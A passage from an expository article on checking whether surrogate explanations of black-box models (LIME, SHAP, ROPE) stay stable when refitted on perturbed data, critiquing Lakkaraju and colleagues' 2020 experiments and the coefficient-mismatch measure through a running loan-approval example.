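# Testing the stability of explanations by refitting surrogate models on perturbed data

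## Surrogate explanations and the meaning of stability

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, that approximates the outputs of a complicated one. People can read the simple model, so they use its weights or rules to explain the complicated model. To test such an explanation by refitting, the analyst alters the data slightly, fits the surrogate again and measures how much its weights or rules change. A large change in the surrogate after a small change in the data suggests that the first explanation depended a good deal on the particular data used to fit it, and less on the complicated model than readers assumed.

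### Black boxes and their surrogates

A bank might train a neural network on its past loans to approve or reject applicants based on their income, credit score, debts and age. The network is a black box, a complex model whose behaviour an analyst tries to explain from outside, by feeding in applications and recording the decisions. The analyst may well have access to the network's internal numbers, but there are several thousand of them, and nobody can tell from reading them why an applicant was rejected.

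To build a surrogate, the analyst collects a set of applications, discards the record of who repaid, and labels each application with the network's decision. She then fits a small tree or a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) to those decisions. The surrogate is meant to reproduce the network's decisions, not to predict repayment. A surrogate that predicted repayment better than the network does would have to disagree with the network on some applications, which would make it a worse explanation.

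Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the procedure as a minimisation. Let $B^*$ be the black box, $\mathcal{E}$ a family of readable models, $p(x)$ the distribution of the inputs and $\ell$ a penalty for disagreement. The surrogate is then

$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\ell(E(x), B^*(x))\right].$$

The input distribution stands in this formula alongside the black box, so the same network can have different best surrogates on different data.

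A surrogate can also be fitted to artificial inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. TREPAN relabels the network's training examples with the network's predictions, then generates more inputs by drawing each feature from its observed distribution, until it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each split in the tree. Artificial inputs labeled by the black box are called pseudo-data, and an analyst can generate as many as needed.

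TREPAN produces a global surrogate, a single tree that approximates the network's behaviour on all inputs. A rejected loan applicant mostly cares about her own case, so a local surrogate, which covers only inputs close to hers, is more useful to her. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

1. LIME describes her application as a list of components that it can keep or replace, here her income, credit score, debts and age.
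2. It makes several thousand variants of the application, each time replacing a random selection of components with other values.
3. The network gives its approval probability for every variant.
4. Each variant receives a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original application.
5. LIME selects a handful of features and fits a linear model to the weighted results.

The linear model $g$ minimises

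$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's output for variant $z$, $z'$ is the list of kept and replaced components, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local. A negative weight on credit score means that keeping the applicant's own score, as against swapping in another, lowers her chance of approval.

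The choice of $\sigma$ matters even before anyone perturbs the data, because the explanation of a decision depends on how much of the surroundings it has to cover. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a toy problem with two features and fitted logistic regressions to its outputs inside circles of decreasing size around one point. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The fit improved as the circle shrank, but a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region is of little use outside it.

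LIME's output is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on the output. Rules and trees instead state conditions, such as "if debts exceed half of income, reject". A decision set is an unordered collection of such if-then rules, each predicting a label. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different output, such as the same application with a credit score 40 points higher, which the network approves. It needs no surrogate, but one can still ask whether it holds when the data changes.

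### Fidelity and correlated features

The usual check on a surrogate is fidelity, which is how often or how closely its outputs match the black box's on given data. Craven and Shavlik measured the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network chose the same class. Across four data sets, this ranged from 85.7%, for recognising a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9%, for congressional votes. For numerical outputs, researchers often use $R^2$, as in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant guess.

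A surrogate can have high fidelity without using the same features as the black box. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example with two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The black box uses only $x_2$ and outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$, while the surrogate applies the same rule to $x_1$ alone. The two agree on every input, so fidelity is 100%, although the explanation names the wrong feature. If the features become independent, the surrogate no longer predicts the black box's output.

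If both features follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, their signs agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. That is 100% at $\rho = 1$, about 86% at $\rho = 0.9$ and 50% at $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0.9$, an explanation built on entirely the wrong feature can therefore still reach about 86% agreement, roughly what TREPAN achieved on its hardest data set.

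In the loan case, let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ credit score, each relative to the bank's average. The surrogate attributes the rejection to low income. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but her credit score stays the same and the network rejects her again. The explanation depended on a correlation between income and credit score, and her raise broke it. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that this situation is typical, because people consult explanations largely to learn how a model will behave when circumstances change, such as whether a model from one hospital will work in another, or whether it has learned a relationship that holds only in the data at hand.

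Refitting can catch some of these failures. If the analyst adds a little independent noise to both features and has the black box label the noisy points, income and credit score are no longer perfectly correlated, and at the few points where they disagree, the labels follow credit score. A surrogate fitted to the new data should therefore give more weight to credit score. But a stable surrogate can still be wrong. Suppose the fitting program breaks ties by choosing whichever column comes first in the file, and that column is income. Fresh samples with the same perfect correlation will then produce the same wrong surrogate every time.

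### Unstable learners in the 1990s

Statisticians and machine learning researchers had met the problem long before anyone fitted surrogates to neural networks on a large scale. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney (1995) describes using decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a manufacturing process. The process engineers had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, yet new batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in the trees, even when Turney could demonstrate high predictive accuracy.

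Correlated features were one source of the trouble. A tree-growing program picks the feature that best separates the classes, and when two features carry almost the same information, which one it picks in a given batch depends on chance. Turney defined the stability of a learning method as the expected agreement between two models that it learns from two independent samples, where agreement is the probability that both models put a random input in the same class. He argued that the random input must not come from the factory's own distribution, because the two features move together there, which hides the difference between the trees. He preferred to draw inputs uniformly from all possible combinations of values. He illustrated the problem with the philosopher who defined a person as a "featherless biped", which fitted every case in his experience until his pupil brought in a plucked chicken.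 The 2020 example makes the same point a quarter of a century later.

The drawback of breaking correlations on purpose is that the models have to classify inputs that would never occur, such as an applicant with a top income, enormous unpaid debts and a spotless credit score. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticizes LIME because its typical sampling ignores dependencies between features, which can make explanations inconsistent. Turney's choice suits someone who wants to know which feature a model relies on, but disagreement on impossible applications is mostly a distraction for someone who only wants to know what the bank will decide about next month's applicants.

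Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. Choosing the best few variables for a regression is unstable, because altering a single case can change which variables are selected. Decision trees and neural networks are also unstable. Ridge regression, which keeps all the variables and limits the overall size of their weights, is stable.

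Instability can be an advantage for prediction. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, grew 50 trees on random resamples of the same data and let them vote, which cut the error rates of single classification trees by between 6% and 77% depending on the data set. Instability is a problem for explanation, because 50 trees are too many for a person to interpret. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reports that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He attributed this to the many models of very different form that have nearly equal error, so a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen.

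Surrogates have the same problem because the same kinds of algorithm produce them. Unlike with Turney's factory trees, however, the analyst can reduce the role of chance by generating as much pseudo-data as computing resources allow. When many candidate trees fit the black box almost equally well, it may still take a very large number of samples to settle on one.

### What the analyst perturbs

To test whether the bank's explanation is stable, the analyst has to choose what to perturb: the single application, the data used to fit the surrogate, or the data used to train the network.

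Changing the application slightly, say by a few dollars of income, while keeping the network fixed tests whether similar applicants receive similar reasons. Some change in the reasons may be legitimate, because the network may treat the two applicants differently if they fall on either side of a threshold. LIME complicates the test further because it also draws new random variants from a new neighbourhood around the changed input.

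Refitting means changing the data behind the surrogate while leaving the network and the application alone. It tests whether the explanation reflects the network or the sample that the analyst happened to use. Because the network stays the same, any change in the explanation comes from the way the analyst made it. If the data shift a lot, however, the best available surrogate may be a different one. The simplest version is to run LIME twice on the same application with different random numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its distance weights. But *Regional Explanations* later listed varying results between runs among LIME's limitations, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, names instability as one of the five main problems that those variants try to fix.

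When the network's own training data changes, the bank retrains the network and the analyst explains the new one. This tests whether a reason the bank gives today will still hold after its next update. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that tells a customer it rejected her mainly because of her low salary. She raises her income, but the bank has meanwhile updated its model, and now her credit score counts against her. The explanation may have been accurate when she received it. This kind of instability can come from the model itself, in which case no improvement in the explanation method would remove it.

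Authors use "stability" for all of these, and "robustness" for several. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a method for building local surrogates, defines stability to cover both noise in the input and a new random seed. Knab and colleagues add changes in the underlying model, and observe that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell which part is responsible. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses neither word as a heading and refers instead to continuity (similar cases get similar explanations) and consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation). The table shows what each work calls a test of the explanation, depending on what changes.

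| Work | The input | The surrogate's data or samples | The black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | stability, adversarial robustness | stability | – |
| Meyer and colleagues | robustness | robustness | stability |
| Knab and colleagues | stability | stability | stability |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | continuity | consistency | continuity |
| *ABLE* | stability | stability | – |
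| *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* | regularity | stability | – |

Meyer and colleagues use "robustness" for a fixed model and "stability" for a changing one, and remark in a footnote that the literature is inconsistent about these terms. Their usage reverses that of the 2020 paper, which also has Himabindu Lakkaraju as an author. In that paper, the "stability" experiment adds noise to the data and refits the surrogate while the black box stays fixed.

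## The original coefficient mismatch experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed ROPE ("robust post hoc explanations") to build surrogates that keep matching the black box when the data change. Their paper is mostly about that method, and only two short paragraphs near the end describe the experiment that adds noise to the data and refits the surrogate. They tested ROPE in three ways. The fidelity test measures how much worse a surrogate matches the black box on people from a different place. The correctness test uses a black box simple enough to read and compares its weights or rules with the surrogate's. The stability test fits one surrogate to the black box on clean data and another to the same black box on noisy data, then compares the two surrogates. Coefficient mismatch was their measure for the correctness test, and they reused it in the stability test.

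### How ROPE fits a surrogate

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the black box on one set of data. ROPE minimises the disagreement under the worst of many possible changes to that data. Let $\delta$ be a list of changes, one for each feature, and $\Delta$ the set of changes that the analyst wants to guard against. Moving every input by $\delta$ turns the distribution $p$ into $p_\delta$, and the ideal surrogate is

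$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\delta(x)}\left[\ell(E(x), B^*(x))\right].$$

This is a minimax objective, because it minimises a maximum. The worst change for the whole population is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which every input gets its own worst change:

$$\min_{E} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} d_E(x+\delta)\Bigr].$$

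Here $d_E(x)$ stands for $\ell(E(x), B^*(x))$, the surrogate's disagreement with the black box at a single input.

Suppose there are only two loan applicants. Raising incomes makes the surrogate wrong about one, and raising debts makes it wrong about the other. No single change makes it wrong about both, so the original objective gives an error of 50%, while the upper bound gives 100%.

The choice of $\Delta$ reflects how people use explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that a reader mostly wants to know what happens when a handful of features change, as with a counterfactual or a question about the effect of gender. They therefore start from changes to at most $s_0$ features, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$. That set is awkward to search, because it isn't convex: halfway between a change to income alone and a change to debts alone is a change to both. They replace the limit on the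 number of features with a limit on the total change:

$$\Delta(s_0, \delta_{\max}) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \leq s_0 \;\text{ and }\; \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \delta_{\max}\}.$$

With $s_0 = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.5$, the strict set allows a change of 0.5 in one feature, and the relaxed set allows that change in two features at once. They describe the relaxed set as always containing the strict one, but this holds only when $\delta_{\max}$ is at most 1. With $s_0 = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 2$, the strict set allows one feature to change by 2 and the relaxed set does not.

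For linear surrogates, ROPE uses adversarial training, a technique for making classifiers withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The program takes an input, finds the change that most increases the surrogate's disagreement with the black box, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the disagreement at the changed input. To find that change quickly, it treats the loss as linear near the input. It then changes the feature with the steepest slope by $\delta_{\max}$, then the next steepest, and so on until the total change reaches $s_0$. Part of each slope comes from the black box, and an analyst who can only query the black box would have to estimate that part with extra queries. A random forest's output moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

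Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues object in *Locally Invariant Explanations* that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, that ROPE seems to suit mainly tabular data, and that it considers only linear shifts. The last complaint applies more to the original objective than to the upper bound. The original objective shifts the whole population in one direction, while the bound also covers changes that move different people in different directions, as long as nobody moves very far.

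Decision sets have no gradients, so ROPE samples random perturbations and uses the worst one. It looks for a limited number of rules that together apply to many inputs and are seldom wrong. A rule is wrong about an input if the black box gives a different label to any perturbed copy, but ROPE checks the rule's condition only at the original input. This shortcut makes the objective submodular, meaning that each extra rule adds less as the set grows, so a known search algorithm has a guarantee on the quality of its result.

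The shortcut also penalizes a correct rule for every case close to the rule's threshold. Suppose the bank's model rejects exactly those applicants whose debts exceed half of their income, and the surrogate contains the same rule. The rule applies to an applicant with debts at 51% of income. If one of the random changes lowers her debts to 49%, the model approves her and the shortcut counts the rule as wrong, even though the rule would no longer apply to her.

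The paper's main theoretical result about explanations, Proposition 3.6, concerns what the surrogate gets right if ROPE succeeds. Suppose that the average worst-case error, measured as an absolute difference in output, is at most $\epsilon$. Let $e_i$ stand for a change of one unit in feature $i$ alone. Then for any $c$ no larger in size than $\delta_{\max}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Bigl[\bigl|\bigl(\hat{E}(x + c\,e_i) - \hat{E}(x)\bigr) - \bigl(B^*(x + c\,e_i) - B^*(x)\bigr)\bigr|\Bigr] \leq 2\epsilon.$$

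When one feature changes and the others stay fixed, the outputs of the surrogate and the black box change by nearly the same amount. The two outputs are within $\epsilon$ of each other on average both before and after the change, so the changes differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

Measuring worst-case error over the permitted changes rules out the surrogate that used income when the network used credit score. Suppose that both features follow a standard normal distribution and are perfectly correlated, and that $\delta_{\max} = 0.5$. For the 38% of applicants within 0.5 of the threshold, a permitted change can move one feature across it without moving the other across. The surrogate with the wrong feature therefore has a worst-case error of 38%, compared with zero under ordinary fidelity. The surrogate with the right feature still has an error of zero.

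The proposition also suggests why ROPE might make explanations more stable. A linear surrogate with weight $w_i$ responds to the change by exactly $c\,w_i$, so $w_i$ must lie within $2\epsilon/\delta_{\max}$ of the black box's average response per unit of change. If $\epsilon$ is small, two surrogates fitted to similar data can't have very different weights. But Lakkaraju and colleagues prove nothing about refitting, and only argue informally that an explanation designed to withstand changed inputs is unlikely to vary much when the inputs change a little. And $\epsilon$ is often not small. A surrogate that disagrees with a yes-or-no black box on 39% of inputs, as one of theirs does, has an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.39, so the bound barely constrains its weights.

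### The fidelity test

The fidelity test uses three data sets, each with people from two places. The bail data cover 31,000 defendants from the courts of two US states and record whether they committed new crimes while on bail. The academic data cover 19,000 students in two school districts and record whether they graduated from high school on time. The health data cover 22,000 patients in two Californian counties and record whether they had been diagnosed with diabetes. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted each surrogate on people from one place and measured its fidelity in both places.

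The experiment compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP and MUSE. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features using an idea from game theory. MUSE, an earlier method by Lakkaraju and others, builds one two-level decision set for the whole black box. LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, so the test combines their explanations of $K$ representative inputs and assigns every other input to the nearest representative. ROPE has a single version and a "multi" version, which sorts the data into $K$ groups and fits a surrogate to each. For a five-layer neural network, the table gives fidelity in the original place and in the new place, with the relative drop in brackets.

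| Surrogate | Bail | Academic | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 (19.0%) | 0.68 → 0.57 (16.2%) | 0.81 → 0.69 (14.8%) |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 (13.2%) | 0.67 → 0.59 (11.9%) | 0.83 → 0.68 (18.1%) |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 (21.3%) | 0.66 → 0.51 (22.7%) | 0.79 → 0.61 (22.8%) |
| ROPE logistic | 0.61 → 0.59 (3.3%) | 0.57 → 0.57 (0.0%) | 0.70 → 0.68 (2.9%) |
| ROPE decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 (4.7%) | 0.65 → 0.63 (3.1%) | 0.73 → 0.69 (5.5%) |
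| ROPE logistic multi | 0.79 → 0.74 (6.3%) | 0.70 → 0.69 (1.4%) | 0.82 → 0.76 (7.3%) |
| ROPE decision set multi | 0.82 → 0.77 (6.1%) | 0.73 → 0.71 (2.7%) | 0.84 → 0.78 (7.1%) |

The single logistic regression shows the smallest drops in agreement with the network, but its agreement was low to begin with. On the bail data, it matched the network 61% of the time in the state it was fitted on, which is less often than LIME did in the other state. The multi versions are a better comparison because they have as many local models as LIME and SHAP, and they do well. The multi decision set matches the network more often than LIME on all three data sets before the shift, and much more often after it.

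Single ROPE surrogates aren't always this weak. When the black box was a support vector machine trained on the bail data, the score of ROPE's single logistic regression fell only from 0.81 to 0.79 in the new state, while LIME's fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

It is harder to tell how much of ROPE's advantage comes from guarding against the worst case, because ROPE also fits each local model to a whole group of people. Each LIME model is fitted to inputs near one person's and then applied to everyone nearest that person. Testing ordinary surrogates fitted to the same groups as ROPE's would have separated the two effects, but Lakkaraju and colleagues didn't do this. They suggest that LIME and SHAP lose less fidelity than MUSE because both perturb inputs to build an explanation, while MUSE uses only the training data.

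They also varied the size of the shift on synthetic data. Each data set had 5,000 points and between 2 and 10 features, and every pair of features had the same correlation, drawn at random between −1 and 1. When the correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity on average over 100 runs, and the other methods lost considerably more. This procedure can't be followed exactly as written, because ten features can't all have correlations below −1/9 with each other. With ten features, about 44% of draws therefore don't correspond to any distribution. The points also have randomly chosen labels, which matters more for the stability test.

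### The correctness test

Fidelity depends only on outputs. To check whether a surrogate has the right weights, Lakkaraju and colleagues needed a black box whose weights they knew, so they trained a logistic regression on people from one place and treated it as the black box. They then built surrogates for it on people from the other place. Coefficient mismatch is the Euclidean distance between the two weight vectors:

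$$\|\hat{E} - B^*\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{w}_i - w^*_i)^2}.$$

If the black box has weights of 0.5 for income, 2.0 for credit score and −1.0 for debts, and the surrogate has 0.9, 1.7 and −1.0, the mismatch is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$. A mismatch of zero means the weights are identical. It has no upper limit, and its value depends on the units of the features.

When the explanation consists of several local models $\hat{E}_1, \dots, \hat{E}_K$, each one counts in proportion to the share of inputs $w_i$ that it serves:

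$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \|\hat{E}_i - B^*\|_2.$$

If one local model has a mismatch of 0.5 and serves 70% of applicants, and another has a mismatch of 1.5 and serves the rest, the total mismatch, weighted by share of applicants, is 0.8. The black box can also be a collection of logistic regressions, one for each group of people, in which case each surrogate is compared with one of those regressions.

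For decision sets, rule match is the number of rules that appear in both the surrogate and the black box, and feature match is the number of features that appear in both. Higher numbers are better. The same weighting applies to collections of decision sets. In the results for the bail data below, "one" means the black box is a single logistic regression or decision set, and "several" means it is a collection.

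| Surrogate | Coefficient mismatch (one / several) | Rule match (one / several) | Feature match (one / several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.37 / 5.01 | – | – |
| SHAP | 4.28 / 4.96 | – | – |
| MUSE | – | 4.39 / 4.42 | 11.81 / 9.23 |
| ROPE logistic | 2.69 / 4.73 | – | – |
| ROPE logistic multi | 2.70 / 2.93 | – | – |
| ROPE decision set | – | 6.23 / 4.78 | 15.87 / 11.23 |
| ROPE decision set multi | – | 6.25 / 7.09 | 16.18 / 16.78 |

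ROPE does best in every column. Its single models do much worse against a collection of black boxes than against just one, as expected, since one set of weights can't equal several different ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the mismatch of 2.70 as about 38.2% more structural similarity, evidently meaning the relative reduction from LIME's 4.37.

The size of the advantage is difficult to interpret. The paper doesn't report the length of the black box's weight vector or its number of rules, so a reader can't tell whether 2.69 is close to the truth, or whether 6.25 matching rules is most of them or a small fraction. Two decision sets can only share a whole number of rules, so 6.23 must be an average over several runs, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the spread.

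A mismatch of 2.69 is also surprisingly large for this task. The black box belongs to the same family as the surrogate, so it is itself a perfect surrogate, with no error on the original data, the shifted data or any worst-case change. The mismatch must therefore come from how the programs fitted the surrogates or from the black-box outputs they were fitted to.

For LIME and SHAP, the numbers being compared may not measure the same thing. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe all the local models in this test as logistic regressions, but LIME normally fits a linear model to the probability. In a logistic regression, one unit of a feature changes the probability by at most about a quarter of the feature's weight. If the experiment used LIME's usual weights, even an ideal LIME explanation would show a mismatch of roughly three quarters of the length of the black box's weight vector. A SHAP score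 is a feature's contribution to one prediction, so a feature with a large weight gets a score near zero for anyone whose value for that feature is average.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark from Lakkaraju's group, gives some reason to suspect this. It also compared explanations of logistic regressions with the true weights, but it looked at which features ranked highest, so the scale didn't matter. On a data set about home-equity credit, LIME found 91% of the most important features on average, SHAP found 19.5%, and random guessing found 14.9%. In the 2020 results, LIME and SHAP look about equally bad. The data sets differ, and the benchmark didn't shift the data, but LIME's high mismatch could come largely from the size of its weights rather than from choosing the wrong features.

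### The stability test

The abstract that accompanied the Lakkaraju and colleagues conference talk mentions only shifts in the data distribution. The abstract in the published proceedings adds stability. The test behind that word starts with 5,000 synthetic points, $D$. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a readable black box on them, either a logistic regression, a decision set or a collection of one or the other. They built a surrogate $\hat{E}$ on $D$, added random noise to every point to make a second data set $D'$, and built another surrogate $\hat{E}'$ on $D'$. The black box stayed the same throughout. For linear models the measure of instability is

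$$\|\hat{E} - \hat{E}'\|_2,$$

and for decision sets it is the number of rules and features that the two surrogates share. In the correctness test, a mismatch is an error, because one of the two models is the truth. Here neither of them is.

ROPE's pairs of surrogates were 18.21% to 21.08% more similar than the pairs from LIME, SHAP or MUSE. The paper reports only this range, with no table. If the percentage means the same as in the correctness test, a 20% improvement could be a fall in mismatch from 5.0 to 4.0 or from 0.05 to 0.04. In the first case both methods are unstable, and in the second neither has a problem worth fixing. The range also covers four kinds of black box, three rival methods, and measures as different as a distance between weights and a count of rules. It supports the claim that ROPE was the more stable method in this setting, but doesn't show whether ROPE was stable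 in absolute terms.

The noise is larger than it looks. Lakkaraju and colleagues call it a small amount and write it as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.2)$, where 0.2 could be the standard deviation or the variance. It is the variance, because they report in a footnote that they tried "other choices of variance" up to 1.0, with similar results. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.45, while the features in their basic recipe have a standard deviation of only 1. About 13% of values change sign, compared with about 6% if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. Independent noise also weakens correlations, so a correlation of 0.9 in $D$ becomes 0.75 in $D'$.

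So the test shows how surrogates react to a moderate change in the data, not to small disturbances such as rounding or measurement error. If the black box were a neural network, it would be legitimate for the surrogate's coefficients to change somewhat after a change of this size in the data. But here the black box is a single logistic regression, so the best logistic surrogate is the same on both data sets and the coefficients shouldn't change.

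The noise also alters every feature, whereas ROPE's set limits the total change to $s_0$ on the assumption that only a few features change. With ten features, the sizes of the noise's changes add up to about 3.6 on average. Unless $s_0$ was at least that large, most of the noisy points lay outside the set, and the guarantee in Proposition 3.6 didn't apply to them. ROPE's advantage in this test would then be an empirical finding that no theorem supports.

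The most serious doubt is whether the labels depend on the features. Lakkaraju and colleagues generated $D$ in the same way as the synthetic data for the fidelity test, where they chose each point's label at random. If the labels are random, the black box has nothing to learn. A logistic regression trained on 5,000 such points, with uncorrelated features, gets weights of around 0.03 in size by chance and gives nearly every input a probability within a few percentage points of 50%.

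The test is still meaningful with random labels, because both surrogates imitate the same fixed black box, however arbitrary, and a good method should recover its weights both times. But people want explanations of models that have learned real patterns, and a strong effect of credit score is easier to find twice than a faint accidental one. ROPE's advantage might shrink or grow on a model with strong effects. The random labels also make the lack of absolute numbers a bigger problem. Surrogates fitted to the probabilities would have tiny weights and mismatches, so a 20% difference between methods might not matter in practice.

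Agarwal and colleagues later built synthetic data that avoid this weakness. They drew points in well-separated clusters with independent features, randomly chose which features matter in each cluster and their weights, and computed the labels from those weights. Any accurate model of such data has to use the right features, so explanations can be compared with a known answer. They built the data to evaluate feature attributions, not to refit surrogates, but the stability test could use the same data.

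### Code and later use

The 2020 paper doesn't link to any code, and its list of settings leaves out $s_0$, $\delta_{\max}$ and the number of random changes for decision sets. Anyone repeating the stability test would have to guess these, along with the number of features and how LIME and SHAP produced their weights. *OpenXAI* has open code for LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, but not for ROPE. The stability measures in *OpenXAI* compare the explanations of an input and a slightly altered copy, without using a second data set.

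Later researchers have taken up separate parts of this work. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) applies a similar minimax objective to counterfactual explanations, but takes the worst case over changes to the model's weights instead of the data. Dhurandhar and colleagues measure "coefficient inconsistency", the average absolute difference between the coefficients that explain an input and those that explain its neighbours. This resembles coefficient mismatch, except that it compares explanations across inputs rather than across data sets.

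The reference literature also mixes up the three tests. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, keeps an online catalogue of the review's measures. The catalogue describes the fidelity test as a comparison between each input and a perturbed copy, although on the real data Lakkaraju and colleagues used different people from a different place. It lists the stability test under "neighborhood continuity", next to measures that alter a single input. The correctness test belongs with the checks against models whose workings are known, but the catalogue's entry for those checks doesn't list the 2020 paper. Dembinsky and colleagues call coefficient mismatch "a common choice" for comparing linear models, and cite only the 2020 paper for it.

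## How to measure the difference between two surrogates

Coefficient mismatch, the distance between two surrogates' weight vectors, is easy to compute, but it can be far out of proportion to how much the change matters. Other measures compare only the ranking or signs of the weights, or ignore the weights and count how often the surrogates' predictions differ.

### Weaknesses of coefficient mismatch

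Suppose a surrogate for the bank's network gives income a weight of 0.00004 per dollar and credit score a weight of 0.010 per point, and refitting changes these to 0.00008 and 0.012. The income weight has doubled, but the mismatch is only 0.002, nearly all of it from credit score. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars, the income weights become 0.04 and 0.08, and the mismatch is 0.040, nearly all of it from income. Changing the unit doesn't change either surrogate's predictions.

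The usual remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each by its standard deviation, which multiplies its weight by that standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $25,000 and credit scores one of 100 points, the standardised weights are (1.0, 1.0) in one surrogate and (2.0, 1.2) in the other, and the mismatch is 1.02 whatever the original units. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't mention standardising the bail data, so units may have affected the mismatches they report.

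Both surrogates need features standardised with the same standard deviations, taken from the original data. Noise with a variance of 0.2, as in the 2020 stability test, raises a feature's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.10. If the analyst standardised the noisy data separately, an unchanged surrogate would seem to have weights about 10% larger.

Standardising doesn't help with correlated features. Let income and credit score have a correlation of 0.99, and suppose one surrogate has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The mismatch is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Yet the two outputs for the same applicant typically differ by only 0.14 (root mean square), while each output has a standard deviation of 1. In general, if $d$ is the difference between the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ the correlation matrix of the features, then for surrogates with equal intercepts

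$$\text{mismatch} = \sqrt{d^\top d}, \qquad \text{root mean square difference in output} = \sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}.$$

The mismatch in weights equals the difference in outputs when the features are uncorrelated. Correlation can also make the mismatch understate the difference in outputs. If refitting raises both weights by 1, the mismatch is again 1.41, but the outputs differ by 2.0, because income and credit score push the output in the same direction.

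The difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) still matters to an applicant considering a better-paid job, though not to a bank that only wants to forecast next month's decisions.

A third problem is overall scale. If a surrogate approves everyone with a positive score, doubling all its weights and its intercept leaves every decision the same. Yet for weights of 0.5 on income, 2.0 on credit score and −1.0 on debts, the mismatch after doubling is 2.29. In a logistic regression, doubling a score from 1 to 2 raises the probability of approval from 73% to 88%, so the change matters only to someone who uses the probabilities.

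The intercept can cause the opposite error. Lakkaraju and colleagues define mismatch on the "weight vectors" but don't say whether these include the intercept. If they don't, two surrogates can have a mismatch of zero and still behave very differently. For example, if scores are normally distributed, lowering the intercept by one standard deviation of the score can cut approvals from 50% to 16%.

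Small weights also make a method look stable. Halving every weight in both surrogates halves the mismatch, and a method that always sets every weight to zero has no mismatch but explains nothing. Dividing the mismatch by the length of the first weight vector removes this effect. It also makes results easier to compare across data sets, because mismatch tends to grow with the number of features. If every weight changes by 0.1, the mismatch is 0.32 with ten features and 1.0 with a hundred.

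When an explanation consists of several local models, the analyst also has to decide which ones to compare. Regrouping the data after adding noise can move an applicant to a different group, so the first model before the change may not correspond to the first model after it. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't describe how they paired local models in the stability test. One solution is to compare the models that apply to each applicant before and after the change.

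### Angles, rankings and signs

People who use explanations at work often pay little attention to the exact weights. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, 19 looked at the signs, and 18 looked at the order of the top features. Twenty-four thought that importance values from different methods weren't directly comparable. That is a good reason to ignore the values when comparing LIME with SHAP, but a weaker one when comparing two runs of LIME, since both produce the same kind of number.

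Four measures cover most of what the data scientists described, along with the problem of scale.

- **Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, $\dfrac{w \cdot w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$. It ignores the overall scale of the weights, but it still depends on units and treats correlated features as unrelated.
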